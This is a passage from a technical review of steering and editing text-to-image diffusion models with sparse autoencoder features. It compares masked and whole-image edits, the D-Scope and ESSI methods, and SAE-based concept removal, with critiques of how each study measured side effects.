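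They also found 20 units that caused visible flaws, and switched those off everywhere. On 10,000 pictures that activated these units strongly, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent when random units were switched off. So switching units off everywhere can improve pictures considerably when those units mostly do harm. But the researchers chose pictures in which the units were highly active, so we can't tell from these scores whether switching them off damages pictures that had no flaws.

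## Steering through the text encoder and in FLUX

All the edits so far changed activations arranged on an image grid, but text-to-image models also use representations that have no grid. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word), and some generators work from a single vector that summarizes a whole picture. An SAE can find features in these vectors too, but you can't draw a mask over them because their entries don't correspond to particular regions of the image.

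FLUX, a diffusion transformer, does have an image grid, so a mask is possible, but its layers process the image and the prompt together.

### One vector for the whole picture

Steering an image generator with SAE features began with embeddings that each describe a whole image. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images, four months before Surkov and colleagues posted their study. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers. Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source diffusion model, can generate a picture from such an embedding, so a user can change some features in a photo's embedding and see the resulting picture.

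Only about 58,000 of the 163,840 features were ever active. The SAE's reconstructions also lost some of the images' visual quality, so Daujotas added the reconstruction error back after each edit. This has the same effect as adding the decoder direction to the original embedding.

To preview the features, Daujotas applied each one to the same template picture, at 7.5 times its highest activation in the dataset. A person judged that 88 percent of 200 random previews clearly showed the intended change. This is a decent test of forced activation, since the template was unrelated to most of the features. But it only measures whether the intended change appeared, not what else changed in the picture. One reader who tried the public demo commented that steering tends to quickly push the model out of distribution and "break the model's skill".

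Some of these features would be hard to mask even if there were a grid. One makes the picture show three of something, and another makes the subject appear to be held.

### Adding a concept to the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained their SAEs on the text encoder. Their main aim was to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity, though they also changed styles and object attributes. The user describes a concept in words, and the method computes

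x′ = x + λ · D · z(c)

Here x is the encoded prompt, c is the encoded concept, z(c) is the list of the SAE's feature activations for c, and D is the decoder matrix. A positive λ adds the concept and a negative λ removes it.

This differs from switching on one feature because the added vector includes every feature that the concept text activates. For nudity, that text is a list of nine terms. Kim and Ghadiyaram also turn off TopK when they steer, because they found it could discard important information. TopK kept 32 of the 3,072 features for each token during training, but without it any number of them can contribute.

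It is unclear how much the SAE contributes here. If b is the SAE's offset and e is its reconstruction error, then D · z(c) = c − b − e, so the method adds the concept's own embedding, c, minus two corrections. Kim and Ghadiyaram compared it with three simpler versions, which add c, c − b or c − e. In their example images, these versions removed the unsafe content less completely or made the pictures worse. Kim and Ghadiyaram conclude that no linear approximation can replace their method, but subtracting both corrections from c gives exactly their formula. The comparison suggests that both corrections help, but it gives little evidence about whether the individual features matter.

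Without steering, an automatic detector found nudity in 17.8 percent of images from 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate content. This fell to 2.59 percent with λ at −0.1 and 0.36 percent at −0.5. The SAE's training data included these prompts, but the method also worked on four sets of adversarial prompts outside that data, where a stronger setting of −0.7 cut the average from 87 to 4.3 percent.

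Because c doesn't depend on the prompt, every prompt gets the same added vector. A request for a field of sheep gets the same push away from nudity as any other. Kim and Ghadiyaram measured the cost on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs:

| | Original model | With nudity removal |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 16.71 | 18.67 |
| CLIP similarity to the caption, times 100 | 31.3 | 30.8 |

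These side effects are small. Of the 13 other removal methods in the comparison, only one had a higher CLIP similarity, though six had a lower (better) Fréchet distance. In a separate study, 22 people compared 50 harmless images from the original model with steered versions. They preferred the steered image 44.7 percent of the time and the original 44.9 percent.

However, none of these measures shows whether the content of each picture stayed the same. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so it could stay the same even if every dog faced the other way. The participants chose the better-looking image, and nobody asked them whether both showed the same scene. Measuring LPIPS between each image and its steered version would have helped. COCO scores at several strengths would also have been useful, since a λ of −0.1 already removed most of the nudity and might have worsened them less.

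In SDXL Turbo, steering with the style concept "full shot" turned a close-up of a dog into a picture of its whole body while preserving the look of its head. The main weakness of this approach is that an edit can also change other objects. Steering with "winter" took the leaves off a tree but also changed the style of the bench next to it. Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that high steering strengths can alter objects in this way, and they suggest that future methods let users select a region.

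The change reaches the bench through cross-attention, and the user has no direct control over how much of it each position receives.

### A single feature in the text encoder

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, steered with one feature at a time. They trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, treating each token as a separate example. To steer, they push the embeddings of the prompt toward a feature, and push the negative embedding, which classifier-free guidance uses in its unconditional pass, away from it. In simplified form:

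prompt embedding + λ · f

negative embedding − λ · f

Guidance then amplifies the edit, as it did when Surkov and colleagues used the same trick with image features in SDXL base.

To label the features, Olson and colleagues first kept those active on nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions, about 10 percent of the total. They then generated four images with and without each feature, and had a vision-language model name the differences. The labels included "elderly", "neon", "desert" and "blonde hair". This method describes what a feature does to a picture, which is more useful for steering than a description of what activates it. But it reduces each feature to one dominant keyword, so it can easily miss side effects.

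They checked the results with CLIP on 100 pairs of prompts and attributes:

| Image | Text | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.264 |
| Steered | Original prompt | 0.216 |
| Steered | Original prompt plus the attribute | 0.228 |

Olson and colleagues emphasize the rise from 0.216 to 0.228, which was statistically significant. But they don't report how well the original images match the longer text, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from the steering and how much from the extra word.

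Steering lowered the match with the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, which is the closest thing in the study to a measure of damage. Naming the attribute recovered only a quarter of the loss. Some loss is reasonable if the feature changes the subject, but a portrait with sunglasses added, for example, should still match its original prompt almost as well. The study didn't measure changes to the background or test leaving a feature on for unrelated prompts.

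Stable Diffusion 3.5 was much harder to steer. It has three text encoders, and many of the features the SAE learned from their combined output had no clear meaning.

### Choosing a word instead of a region

*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) steers individual words in the prompt as a partial substitute for a mask, since a prompt has no grid. If the prompt describes a woman and a child, the user can apply "laughing" only to the token "woman". The method works on the output of T5, a text encoder that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both use.

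To find a direction for laughing, a language model first writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether someone is laughing. For each pair, the method keeps the SAE features whose activation rises most relative to the plain prompt. It then combines the 100 results into one direction d. The edited token is

e′ = decode(encode(e) + ω · d)

where ω sets the strength. Kamenetsky and colleagues write that setting ω to zero recovers the original token, but strictly it gives the SAE's reconstruction of it.

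The generator starts from the same noise as before. The edit's strength is close to zero in the first denoising steps and then grows exponentially up to a limit, so the layout can form before the edit takes full effect. Without this schedule, an edit that made a woman look angry also slightly changed her hair color, necklace and dress texture.

In one picture with two people, the method aged one of them and left the other and the background alone. Kamenetsky and colleagues also ran a user study with 390 comparisons against four other FLUX editing methods. Participants thought the new method preserved the original image better 59 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the competitor.

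Choosing which word to steer limits which object changes, but other attributes of that object can change too. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green gave it a cartoonish look. Kamenetsky and colleagues attribute these failures to associations in the generator itself. A mask around the whole woman probably wouldn't have kept her from becoming a man, though one around her chin might have.

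The method also depends on what the prompt mentions. The token "dogs" in "two dogs" can't single out one dog, and a wall that the prompt doesn't mention has no token.

### Text and image together in FLUX

FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters and two kinds of transformer block. *FluxSpace* (2025) explains that the joint blocks keep text and image in separate feature spaces and combine them through attention. The single blocks don't keep the two separate.

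In FLUX, an edit can also spread beyond a mask through the text tokens, which can take in information from the edited image positions and pass it to the rest of the image in later layers. This can't happen in SDXL Turbo's U-net, where the encoded prompt stays the same while the image changes. Nobody has measured how much this route adds to the ordinary spread between image positions.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, had trouble training an SAE on FLUX. When they used FLUX's activations unchanged, more than 99 percent of the SAE's features died, even with an extra loss term meant to revive them. The SAE still explained over 60 percent of the variance, so anyone who looked only at reconstruction quality could have missed the problem.

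This happened because a few dozen directions contained most of the variance. Suppose one component of an activation typically varies by 100 and another by 1. Ignoring the first produces a squared error 10,000 times as large as ignoring the second, so training concentrates on the first, even if the second represents something more interesting.

Shabalin and colleagues solved this with whitening. They rotated the activations to make the components uncorrelated, then rescaled each component to have the same variance. This reduced the share of dead features to under 30 percent. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well. Surkov and colleagues don't mention a similar problem with FLUX, perhaps because they trained on the update a layer makes instead of the full activation.

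### Which image positions receive the feature

Both groups focused on layer 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, a version that can generate an image in one step. Shabalin and colleagues chose it because it is about halfway through the model by parameter count. Surkov and colleagues chose it because its activations were unusually large and changing it strongly affected the image.

| | Surkov and colleagues | Shabalin and colleagues |
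|---|---|---|
| Training data for the SAE | Updates from layer 18, one million prompts | Full activations, 30 million tokens |
| Where they add the feature | Output of every layer from 18 on | Output of the layer the SAE was trained on, mainly 18 |
| Denoising steps | 4-step Schnell and 25-step Dev | First 5 of 7 steps in Schnell |
| Image positions | Drawn masks in the main examples; not stated for the others | A rectangular area |

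Shabalin and colleagues add the decoder direction to a rectangular block of the image grid, which makes this a masked intervention. They don't give the size of the rectangles in their examples, though, and a rectangle could cover the whole image.

Surkov and colleagues are less clear about when they used masks. They say they drew masks for the examples at the start of their paper, which include some from FLUX Schnell. For their other FLUX examples, they say only that they multiply the feature by a strength and add it to each layer's output. EPFL's project page has FLUX demos in which visitors can change the strength with a slider.

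Adding the feature after every layer makes the edit much stronger than the strength value alone suggests, because whatever one layer receives carries over to the next. After ten layers, the activation contains up to ten copies of the feature, apart from any changes the layers make in response. Surkov and colleagues report that this method gave high-quality results, and that features from one-step Schnell also worked in four-step Schnell and in FLUX Dev, a slower model.

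Shabalin and colleagues had more trouble. Their anime feature changed a picture generated from the prompt "A cartoon" but not one generated from "A person". They conclude that the prompt needs to be related to the feature, and suggest that features in later layers do little unless they fit what the earlier layers have produced. Similarly, Bau and colleagues could add doors to buildings but not to the sky.

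This is the most direct evidence on FLUX about forcing a feature on an unrelated prompt, but it comes from one feature and two prompts. A weak edit could explain the result equally well. If so, adding the anime feature after every later layer might also have changed the person, but nobody has tried both methods on the same feature.

Steering at all seven steps caused visible artifacts, so Shabalin and colleagues stopped after five, leaving the model two steps to clean up the picture. Subtracting features sometimes worked, but it removed only small details and required much more complex prompts.

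Neither group scored its edits or compared editing a region with editing the whole image. Xu and colleagues later tested masked edits in diffusion transformers on a much larger scale.

### Starting from a labeled attribute

In all these studies, researchers train an SAE without labels and then work out what its features represent. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add a step that uses labeled attributes to choose features. They test the method on models that generate only faces, dogs or churches and take no text prompt. They intervene in the U-net's bottleneck, as Tinaz and colleagues did in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

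For an attribute such as smiling, the method uses 1,000 real images to learn a linear map W from the SAE's features to a change in the activation. It then picks the feature with the largest weight in W, and adds

Δh = W · (α ⊙ z)

Here z contains the feature activations, and α is the strength for the chosen feature and zero for all others. The intervention is proportional, so it needs no drawn mask, and it happens once during generation.

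For this to work, the "smiling" feature must already be active on faces that aren't smiling. Classifying faces as smiling or unsmiling from this feature alone was only 67 percent accurate, against 50 percent by chance. Using 16 features raised accuracy to 99 percent. The "smiling" feature may therefore represent something more general about the face that W turns into a smile.

To measure side effects, He and colleagues use classifiers for many facial attributes and calculate the Editing Precision Ratio:

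ratio = average change in the target attribute / average change in the other attributes

They also measure LPIPS and use a face recognition model to score how well the edited face matches the original, with a higher match score meaning the faces are more similar. Each row in the table covers 32 images.

| Attribute | Precision ratio | Best competing method | LPIPS | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
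| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.36 | 0.243 | 0.566 |
| Big nose | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.191 | 0.761 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 0.305 | 0.387 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 2.06 | 0.233 | 0.562 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.221 | 0.686 |
| No edit, only reconstruction | – | – | 0.169 | 0.943 |

CASL has the highest ratio for all five attributes, but its lead is clear only for smiling, and even there the scores vary a lot between images. The ratio of 1.06 for a big nose means the average unrelated attribute changed almost as much as the nose did, at least as measured by the classifiers. He and colleagues write that the edits leave identity largely unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the fall in face similarity from 0.943 to between 0.387 and 0.761, although making someone look younger will always change the face somewhat.

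With one feature, the precision ratio stayed roughly constant as the strength increased, so the side effects grew roughly in proportion to the intended change. With several features, the ratio fell, so the side effects grew faster than the intended change. Goodfire found that a cat's head needed a blend of features, whereas here a single feature gave the cleanest edit. But Goodfire was creating an object, while the edit here adjusted an existing face.

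### Working without a mask

Whole-image methods are easy to use because someone can type "winter" or move a slider before generation starts, without knowing where anything will appear in the picture. Kim and Ghadiyaram's method adds only 0.14 seconds to the 3.02 seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes per image. An SAE for a text encoder can also work with several generators, as Kamenetsky and colleagues showed with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. For changes to the season or the framing, a mask would have to cover most of the picture anyway.

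However, without a mask, the user can't protect the bench from changes. Unintended changes are also harder to measure, because there is no protected area to compare with the original. The classifiers that He and colleagues use can separate intended from unintended changes, but only for attributes the researchers chose to include.

Limiting the effect on other prompts may be easier. The embedding exists before the first denoising step, so a system could check which features are active and intervene only when necessary. In a reply to a reader, Daujotas describes rules of this kind, such as blocking natural disasters only when certain subjects are in the image. Daujotas says they worked "pretty well" but gives no data. Kim and Ghadiyaram apply no such condition.

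## D-Scope: a thousand masked edits with one feature each

In the FLUX experiments, researchers switched on single features in a diffusion transformer but didn't score the results. Xu and colleagues scored theirs in September 2026, using a benchmark of 1,000 edits that each switch on one feature inside a mask. A text query selects the feature, and a segmentation model draws the mask. The benchmark scores the change outside the mask separately, which RIEBench couldn't do because it computed LPIPS over the whole picture.

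D-Scope used three generators. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt are small (0.6 billion parameters) and can generate an image in one step. The third, the SANA teacher, is the slower model that SANA-Sprint was trained to imitate. D-Scope trained 75 SAEs with 18,432 features each for each one-step model, varying the layer, the type of SAE and how the activations were prepared. For steering, it used the 15 SAEs from a middle layer of each one-step model, and used SANA-Sprint's 15 to steer the teacher too.

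### From "red dress" to a feature

A decoder direction is a vector in the generator's activation space, so a phrase can't be compared with it directly. Xu and colleagues instead compare the phrase with pictures that activate the feature.

They generate 10,000 images. In each one they find the position where a given feature is most active, and cut out a patch four grid cells wide around it. They keep the 64 patches with the highest activation. SigLIP 2, an image-text model of the same kind as CLIP, turns each patch into an embedding, and a weighted average of the 64 embeddings represents the feature:

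v = normalize(Σ aⱼ · E(Pⱼ))

Here Pⱼ is a patch, aⱼ is the feature's activation on that patch, and E is SigLIP 2's image encoder. Nobody has to caption the features, and a user can check the choice of feature by looking at the patches.

Direct retrieval embeds the query and picks the feature whose average v is most similar to that embedding. This can fail for "red dress" because the phrase names both an object and a color. In the paper's example, feature 14976 matches the query mainly because of the dress, so switching it on in a picture of a dress won't turn the dress red.

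Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference phrase first:

r = normalize(t("red dress") − t("dress"))

where t is the text embedding. If the original prompt asked for a green dress, the reference is "green dress" instead.

A made-up example with two dimensions, "dress" and "red", shows the effect. Let "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" be (1, 0). Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after rescaling to length one.

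| Feature | Direct score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|
| Dress (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| Red (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Direct retrieval picks the dress feature, while contrastive retrieval picks the red feature. The red feature may represent red on any object, so here the mask has to restrict it to the dress. If it were switched on across the whole grid, it would presumably redden the wall too.

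The search covers only features that were active in at least 64 of the 10,000 images, which was 41 percent of all features. The number per SAE ranged from 373 to 18,298. As Shabalin and colleagues found with FLUX, an SAE can reconstruct activations well while using few of its features. One SAE for an early layer of Nitro captured 99.97 percent of the variance while using 1.5 percent of its features. Initializing the SAE's offset at the average activation instead of zero made the searchable set 1.8 to 4.4 times as large for two of the three SAE types.

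### What each term of the edit does

The intervention adds the chosen feature to the activation h at every denoising step:

h′ = h + M · ρ · R(t) · u

The mask M comes from the segmentation model SAM 3, which outlines the object in the unedited picture. The outline stays the same for every strength.

The vector u is the decoder direction rescaled to length one. Xu and colleagues computed R(t), the typical length of an activation, from 200 unedited images, separately for each generator and denoising step. If activations grow during a run of the teacher, the added vector grows with them.

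The experiments used ten values of the relative strength ρ, from 0.05 to 1.5. If h has the typical length and u is perpendicular to it, ρ = 0.15 turns the activation by about 9 degrees, ρ = 0.30 by 17 degrees and ρ = 1.5 by 56 degrees. At the top of the range, the added vector is longer than the activation, which probably makes the result out-of-distribution.

### The benchmark and its two scores

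The benchmark has 100 target concepts, 20 in each of five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Color | A green dress becomes red |
| Material | A wooden chair becomes metal |
| Texture or pattern | A plain shirt becomes striped |
| Local appearance | Straight hair becomes curly |
| Local state or geometry | A closed umbrella opens |

Each concept comes in ten contexts. Five prompts leave the attribute unspecified, and the other five specify a competing one. For the query "rose in full bloom", one prompt describes a rose in a garden, and the paired prompt describes a closed rose bud in the same garden.

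With the second kind of prompt, the feature conflicts with the text, but only mildly, because the picture always contains the right object. None of the cases involve a mismatch such as adding tiger stripes to a classroom.

The target gain measures how much better the object matches the query after the edit. It is the SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object in the edited picture, minus the same similarity in the unedited picture. The crop is a rectangle slightly larger than the object, so it usually contains some background.

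The outside change is the average LPIPS beyond a 12-pixel margin around the mask. The margin fixes a weakness of Surkov and colleagues' locality test, which couldn't distinguish a blurry edge from a change to the background.

Xu and colleagues compare single-feature edits with two reference methods. The first rewrites the prompt, for example to ask for a red dress, and starts from the same noise. The second adds a dense direction inside the same mask at the same ten strengths. As in RIEBench, this direction requires generating the target picture first.

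### One feature, a dense direction and a new prompt

The table gives target gains in thousandths of cosine similarity, averaged over the cases and three sets of starting noise. For each case, the masked methods use the strength with the highest gain. The bottom two rows are averages over all 15 SAEs.

| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | Outside LPIPS | Nitro: gain | Outside LPIPS | SANA teacher: gain | Outside LPIPS |
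|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 0.393 | 36.4 | 0.290 | 39.3 | 0.421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 0.147 | 29.0 | 0.060 | 34.8 | 0.219 |
| One feature, best SAE | 33.4 | 0.166 | 22.6 | 0.054 | 30.0 | 0.242 |
| One feature, contrastive | 30.6 | 0.160 | 19.9 | 0.052 | 28.4 | 0.239 |
| One feature, direct | 21.8 | 0.161 | 17.9 | 0.058 | 19.8 | 0.222 |

With the best SAE, one feature achieved 86 percent of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78 percent on Nitro and 86 percent on the teacher. Contrastive retrieval, which does not use the target picture, averaged 79, 69 and 82 percent.

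Change outside the mask depended far more on the generator than on the SAE. With single features, LPIPS outside the mask was 0.147 to 0.176 on SANA-Sprint, 0.047 to 0.064 on Nitro and 0.213 to 0.255 on the teacher. The teacher's higher values make sense because it adds the vector at more steps, and each step starts from a latent that earlier edits have altered. Nitro's low values are harder to explain, but its gains were also the smallest, so it may respond less to this kind of edit.

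Masked steering achieves most of the gain from rewriting the prompt, with less change outside the mask. On SANA-Sprint, the best SAE achieved 88 percent of the new prompt's gain with 42 percent of its change outside the mask. The figures were 62 and 19 percent on Nitro, and 76 and 57 percent on the teacher. A new prompt can rearrange the entire scene, while the masked edit mostly changes the object already there.

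On both SANA models, the dense direction had a higher gain than the average contrastive feature and changed less outside the mask, even though it blends every difference between two images. On Nitro, single features changed the surroundings slightly less, but they also changed the target much less. These scores don't show that a single feature makes cleaner edits, so the reason to use one is that a user can find it with a few words and inspect it.

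Color and texture were easier to change than state or geometry. As with the pose changes in RIEBench, this is probably because every masked position gets the same vector.

SAEs with more searchable features didn't always do better. The three with the fewest were the weakest on every generator, but on Nitro the two best SAEs had fewer than 1,600 each and gained 22.6, while one with 18,189 gained only 18.5.

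### How the choice of strength affects the scores

The researchers used feature 5824 to make a dress red. Raising the strength ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the outside change but didn't increase the target gain, apparently because the dress was already as red as SigLIP 2 could detect.

This affects the whole table, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength with the highest target gain for each case and recorded the outside change in that image. If two strengths tied, they took the one with less outside change. But if ρ = 0.30 had scored even slightly higher than 0.15, the table would include the image with almost twice the outside change. A user who accepted 95 percent of the maximum gain could probably get much less outside change, so the LPIPS values are not the lowest obtainable.

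Picking the best of ten strengths also inflates the gains. Even a useless direction changes the crop a little, and at one of the ten strengths the result will probably look slightly more like the query. The steering benchmark doesn't include a random direction or a randomly chosen feature, so we can't tell how large this effect is. If a random direction gained 10 thousandths on SANA-Sprint, subtracting that from both methods would lower the best SAE's share of the dense gain from 86 to 81 percent. A moderate correction should therefore change the ratio only a little, but the positive average gain of every SAE is weak evidence by itself that steering worked.

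The rewritten prompt had only one attempt per case, while the masked methods had ten. This may be why the dense direction scored higher than the rewritten prompt on SANA-Sprint.

SigLIP 2 also finds the feature, scores the result and picks the strength. If it mistakes an orange tint for wood, a bad edit can pass all three stages. Such errors don't obviously explain why contrastive retrieval did better, because direct retrieval uses the same model and exactly the same query as the score. Still, a different model or human judges should have scored the pictures.

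Xu and colleagues never ran these edits without a mask, which is the main gap in the comparison between global and masked steering. In the benchmark and its appendices, they didn't apply the same feature to the whole grid, or inside a mask of the same size in the wrong place. A masked edit on SANA-Sprint produced an LPIPS of about 0.16 outside the mask, but we don't know what a global edit would have produced. Their style suppression test uses no drawn mask, but it rescales a feature where it is already active, so it can't fill this gap.

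### More control without more locality

Contrastive retrieval had a higher average gain than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons (15 SAEs on each of three generators), but the features it chose were not consistently more precise. Compared with direct retrieval, change outside the mask fell for 14 of 15 SAEs on Nitro and 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, and rose for all 15 on the teacher.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because they select a feature by what activates it, while whether its effect stays local depends on what its decoder direction adds to the model's activations. A feature could be active only on red fabric and still have a direction that warms the lighting of the whole scene. The 64 patches would show the red fabric but not the effect on the lighting.

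This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. SANA-Sprint and its teacher used the same SAEs and, for each query, the same features, but contrastive retrieval left the average outside change almost the same on one and raised it on the other. Locality must therefore also depend on how the generator processes the direction afterward. The selected strengths could also account for some of the difference, since a feature that keeps improving the target at high ρ will end up with more outside change. Comparing the two retrieval methods at equal gain would help separate these explanations.

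### What a feature detects and what it does

An SAE learns an encoder and a decoder for each feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a study of language models, describes the encoder as reading from the model's activations and the decoder as writing into them. A feature may be easy to interpret from its encoder but not its decoder, or the reverse. D-Scope's patches describe the encoder side, while its edits use only the decoder.

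Xu and colleagues found that one SANA-Sprint feature, number 4867, separated nude from non-nude pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.980 on 118 images (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This makes it a promising detector, but they didn't test what adding it to a picture would do.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features of Gemma 2, a family of Google language models, in two ways. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words its decoder direction points to. The output score measures whether forcing the feature on makes those words more likely in the model's output. Few features scored high on both.

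One feature was strongly active on the word "primary". Forcing it at moderate strength did nothing useful. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero, but forcing it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. High input scores appeared mostly in early layers, and high output scores mostly in late ones.

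Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. The score on a standard benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. An image version of this test could switch on each candidate feature in a few neutral pictures and check whether the query's attribute appears. It would need a second score for locality, since an output score measures only the wanted effect.

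A feature's effect can also vary with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 across many prompts and compared how each removal shifted the output probabilities. The shift had a consistent direction for only a few features. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, had somewhat more regular effects than features involved in operations, such as copying an earlier word from the prompt. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and matter to the model without providing a stable direction for steering.

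They removed active features instead of switching on inactive ones, so the result applies only loosely to D-Scope. But it is a reason to look at each context as well as the average. If a feature works in five of its ten contexts and ruins the other five, its average gain could match that of a feature that works moderately well in all ten.

An experiment on an image generator shows that position matters too. In *LOCUS*, Huang (2026) studied Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a 24 by 24 grid of 576 tokens, row by row from the top. A simple classifier identified an object's color from the tokens with 67 percent accuracy, against 10 percent by chance. Huang then added a color direction, taken from the classifier rather than an SAE, while the prompt specified a different color.

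Adding it only to the earliest tokens produced the new color in 26.7 percent of trials, about as often as a random direction did. Adding it to every token worked nearly every time. The earliest tokens form the top of the picture, so an edit there largely misses a car in the middle. In a related test, Huang copied activations from a picture with a different color, four rows at a time. Copying rows in the upper half often changed the object's color, but copying the bottom eight rows never did.

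A direction with the right meaning can therefore fail if the mask is in the wrong place. D-Scope avoids this by outlining the object first. Huang's result also shows why a random direction is a useful control. Without one, a success rate of 26.7 percent might have looked like weak steering.

### ESSI: starting from a named object

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, searches for features that match a named object and uses them to steer SDXL Turbo. The method generates 25 pictures of the object, uses SAM 3 to outline the object in each, and ranks the features in Surkov and colleagues' SAEs by their share of the activation inside the outlines, minus their share in pictures of other objects. The title calls this "semantic search", but the method doesn't compare text with features as D-Scope does.

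ESSI can keep up to 64 features. It chooses the smallest set with which a linear classifier can tell the object from the background almost as well as with all the features.

To insert the object, Baker adds these features inside the outline of something else, for example to put a sandwich where the bears are. Another classifier, applied to the edited activations, sets the strength. ESSI uses the weakest strength at which this classifier identifies 95 percent of the masked positions as the new object, up to a limit. Because the search doesn't generate trial edits, it takes about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, an earlier method that tries many settings and scores the resulting pictures.

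Baker tested 20 objects, each on 19 pictures of other objects, and scored the results with the Editing Precision Ratio that He and colleagues used for faces. Here the ratio is the change in an image classifier's score for the inserted object divided by the average change for the other 19 objects.

| Features selected by | Ratio, automatic strength | Ratio, strength from a search on removal |
|---|---|---|
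| ESSI | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 1.86 | 1.88 |
| SAeUron | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 0.54 | 0.51 |

(Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing are two other inexpensive methods that use classifiers. Baker had to retrain CASL for a new model and for objects instead of faces, which may explain its low score.)

ESSI averaged 1.99 but varied widely between objects. With the automatic strength, the ratio was 5.4 for dogs but 0.47 for rabbits, and it was below 1 for six of the 20 objects. For those six, the classifier's score for the inserted object changed less than its average score for the other objects did. The gap between reading and writing also appears in this image generator. Baker set the strength so that a classifier would recognize the object in the edited activations, but this didn't ensure that the object dominated the change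 in the picture. As Baker notes, the check covers only the edited block.

The ratio is a crude measure of side effects, though. If a dog replaces a bear, the score for "bear" should fall, but the ratio counts that fall as an unwanted change. It also ignores the direction of each change, so lowering the score for "dog" would count as success. And it doesn't measure the background, so we can't compare these results with D-Scope's outside LPIPS.

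Baker inserted objects through all four of SDXL Turbo's main blocks. With the automatic strength, ESSI's ratio was highest in the composition block, at 1.99. It was 1.82 in the style block and less than 1.2 in the other two. RIEBench selected few features from the composition block, but this result suggests that the block's features are useful for adding whole objects.

To remove an object, Baker rescales the same features across the whole grid, without a mask. With the automatic strength, the classifier no longer recognized the object in 67.6 percent of the target pictures, and it still recognized the right object in 99.0 percent of 950 other pictures. SAeUron, after a more compute-intensive search, reached 93.7 and 98.3 percent. Other pictures suffer little damage partly because the edit is proportional, so it adds nothing where the features are inactive. Forced insertion doesn't have this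 protection, so it relies on the mask.

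## Concept removal: measured damage to the image and to other prompts

Studies that switch features on mostly measure whether the intended concept appears, and sometimes how much the rest of the image changes. They rarely test unrelated prompts with the feature still on. Researchers who remove concepts have to test unrelated prompts, because a removal is supposed to stay active for every user. Their experiments provide some of the best measurements of side effects, although they suppress features rather than activate them.

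Researchers also call concept removal "unlearning" or "concept erasure". The SAE-based methods below leave the generator's weights unchanged and use an SAE to change its activations while it generates the image.

### Finding a concept's features and suppressing them

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained two SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one on a block that mostly affects objects and one on a block that mostly affects style. Each has 20,480 features and covers all the denoising steps.

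To find the features for cats, for example, SAeUron runs prompts about cats and 19 other objects through the model, with 80 prompts per object. At each denoising step, a feature's score is its share of all activation on cat prompts minus its share on the other prompts. RIEBench also scores features by a difference between two shares. SAeUron keeps the 1 to 30 highest-scoring features, depending on the object, and ignores features that are active almost everywhere.

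During generation, the method checks each chosen feature at each position:

z′ = γ · m · z if z > t

z′ = z otherwise

Here, z is the feature's activation at that position, m is its average activation on prompts for the concept, and γ is a negative multiplier. The threshold t is the feature's average activation over the whole set of prompts, including those for other objects.

This is a strong form of proportional intervention. If m is 1 and γ is −20, a feature with activation 2 ends up at −40. This corresponds to β = −21 in the notation of the locality test, where β = −1 is enough to set the feature to zero.

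Setting features to zero rarely removed objects. When Cywiński and Deja zeroed between 1 and 30 features for cats, dogs and towers, a classifier missed the object in less than 9 percent of images. With 20 features and the multiplier γ at −15, it missed the object in 95.7 percent. The final multipliers for objects ranged from −5 to −30, whereas a single feature with γ at −1 was enough to remove each of the styles.

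Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, wanted one feature per concept, so that nobody has to search for the right combination. They start from a trained SAE and continue training it with labels taken from the prompts. An extra loss term rewards the assigned feature for responding strongly when its concept is present:

loss = −log σ(v)

where v is the feature's value before TopK and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Another term discourages object features from rising and falling together with style features. Only the multiplier then needs tuning, which takes 7 trials per concept instead of 210. (A later method, described in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), trains whole patterns of features to differ between concepts.)

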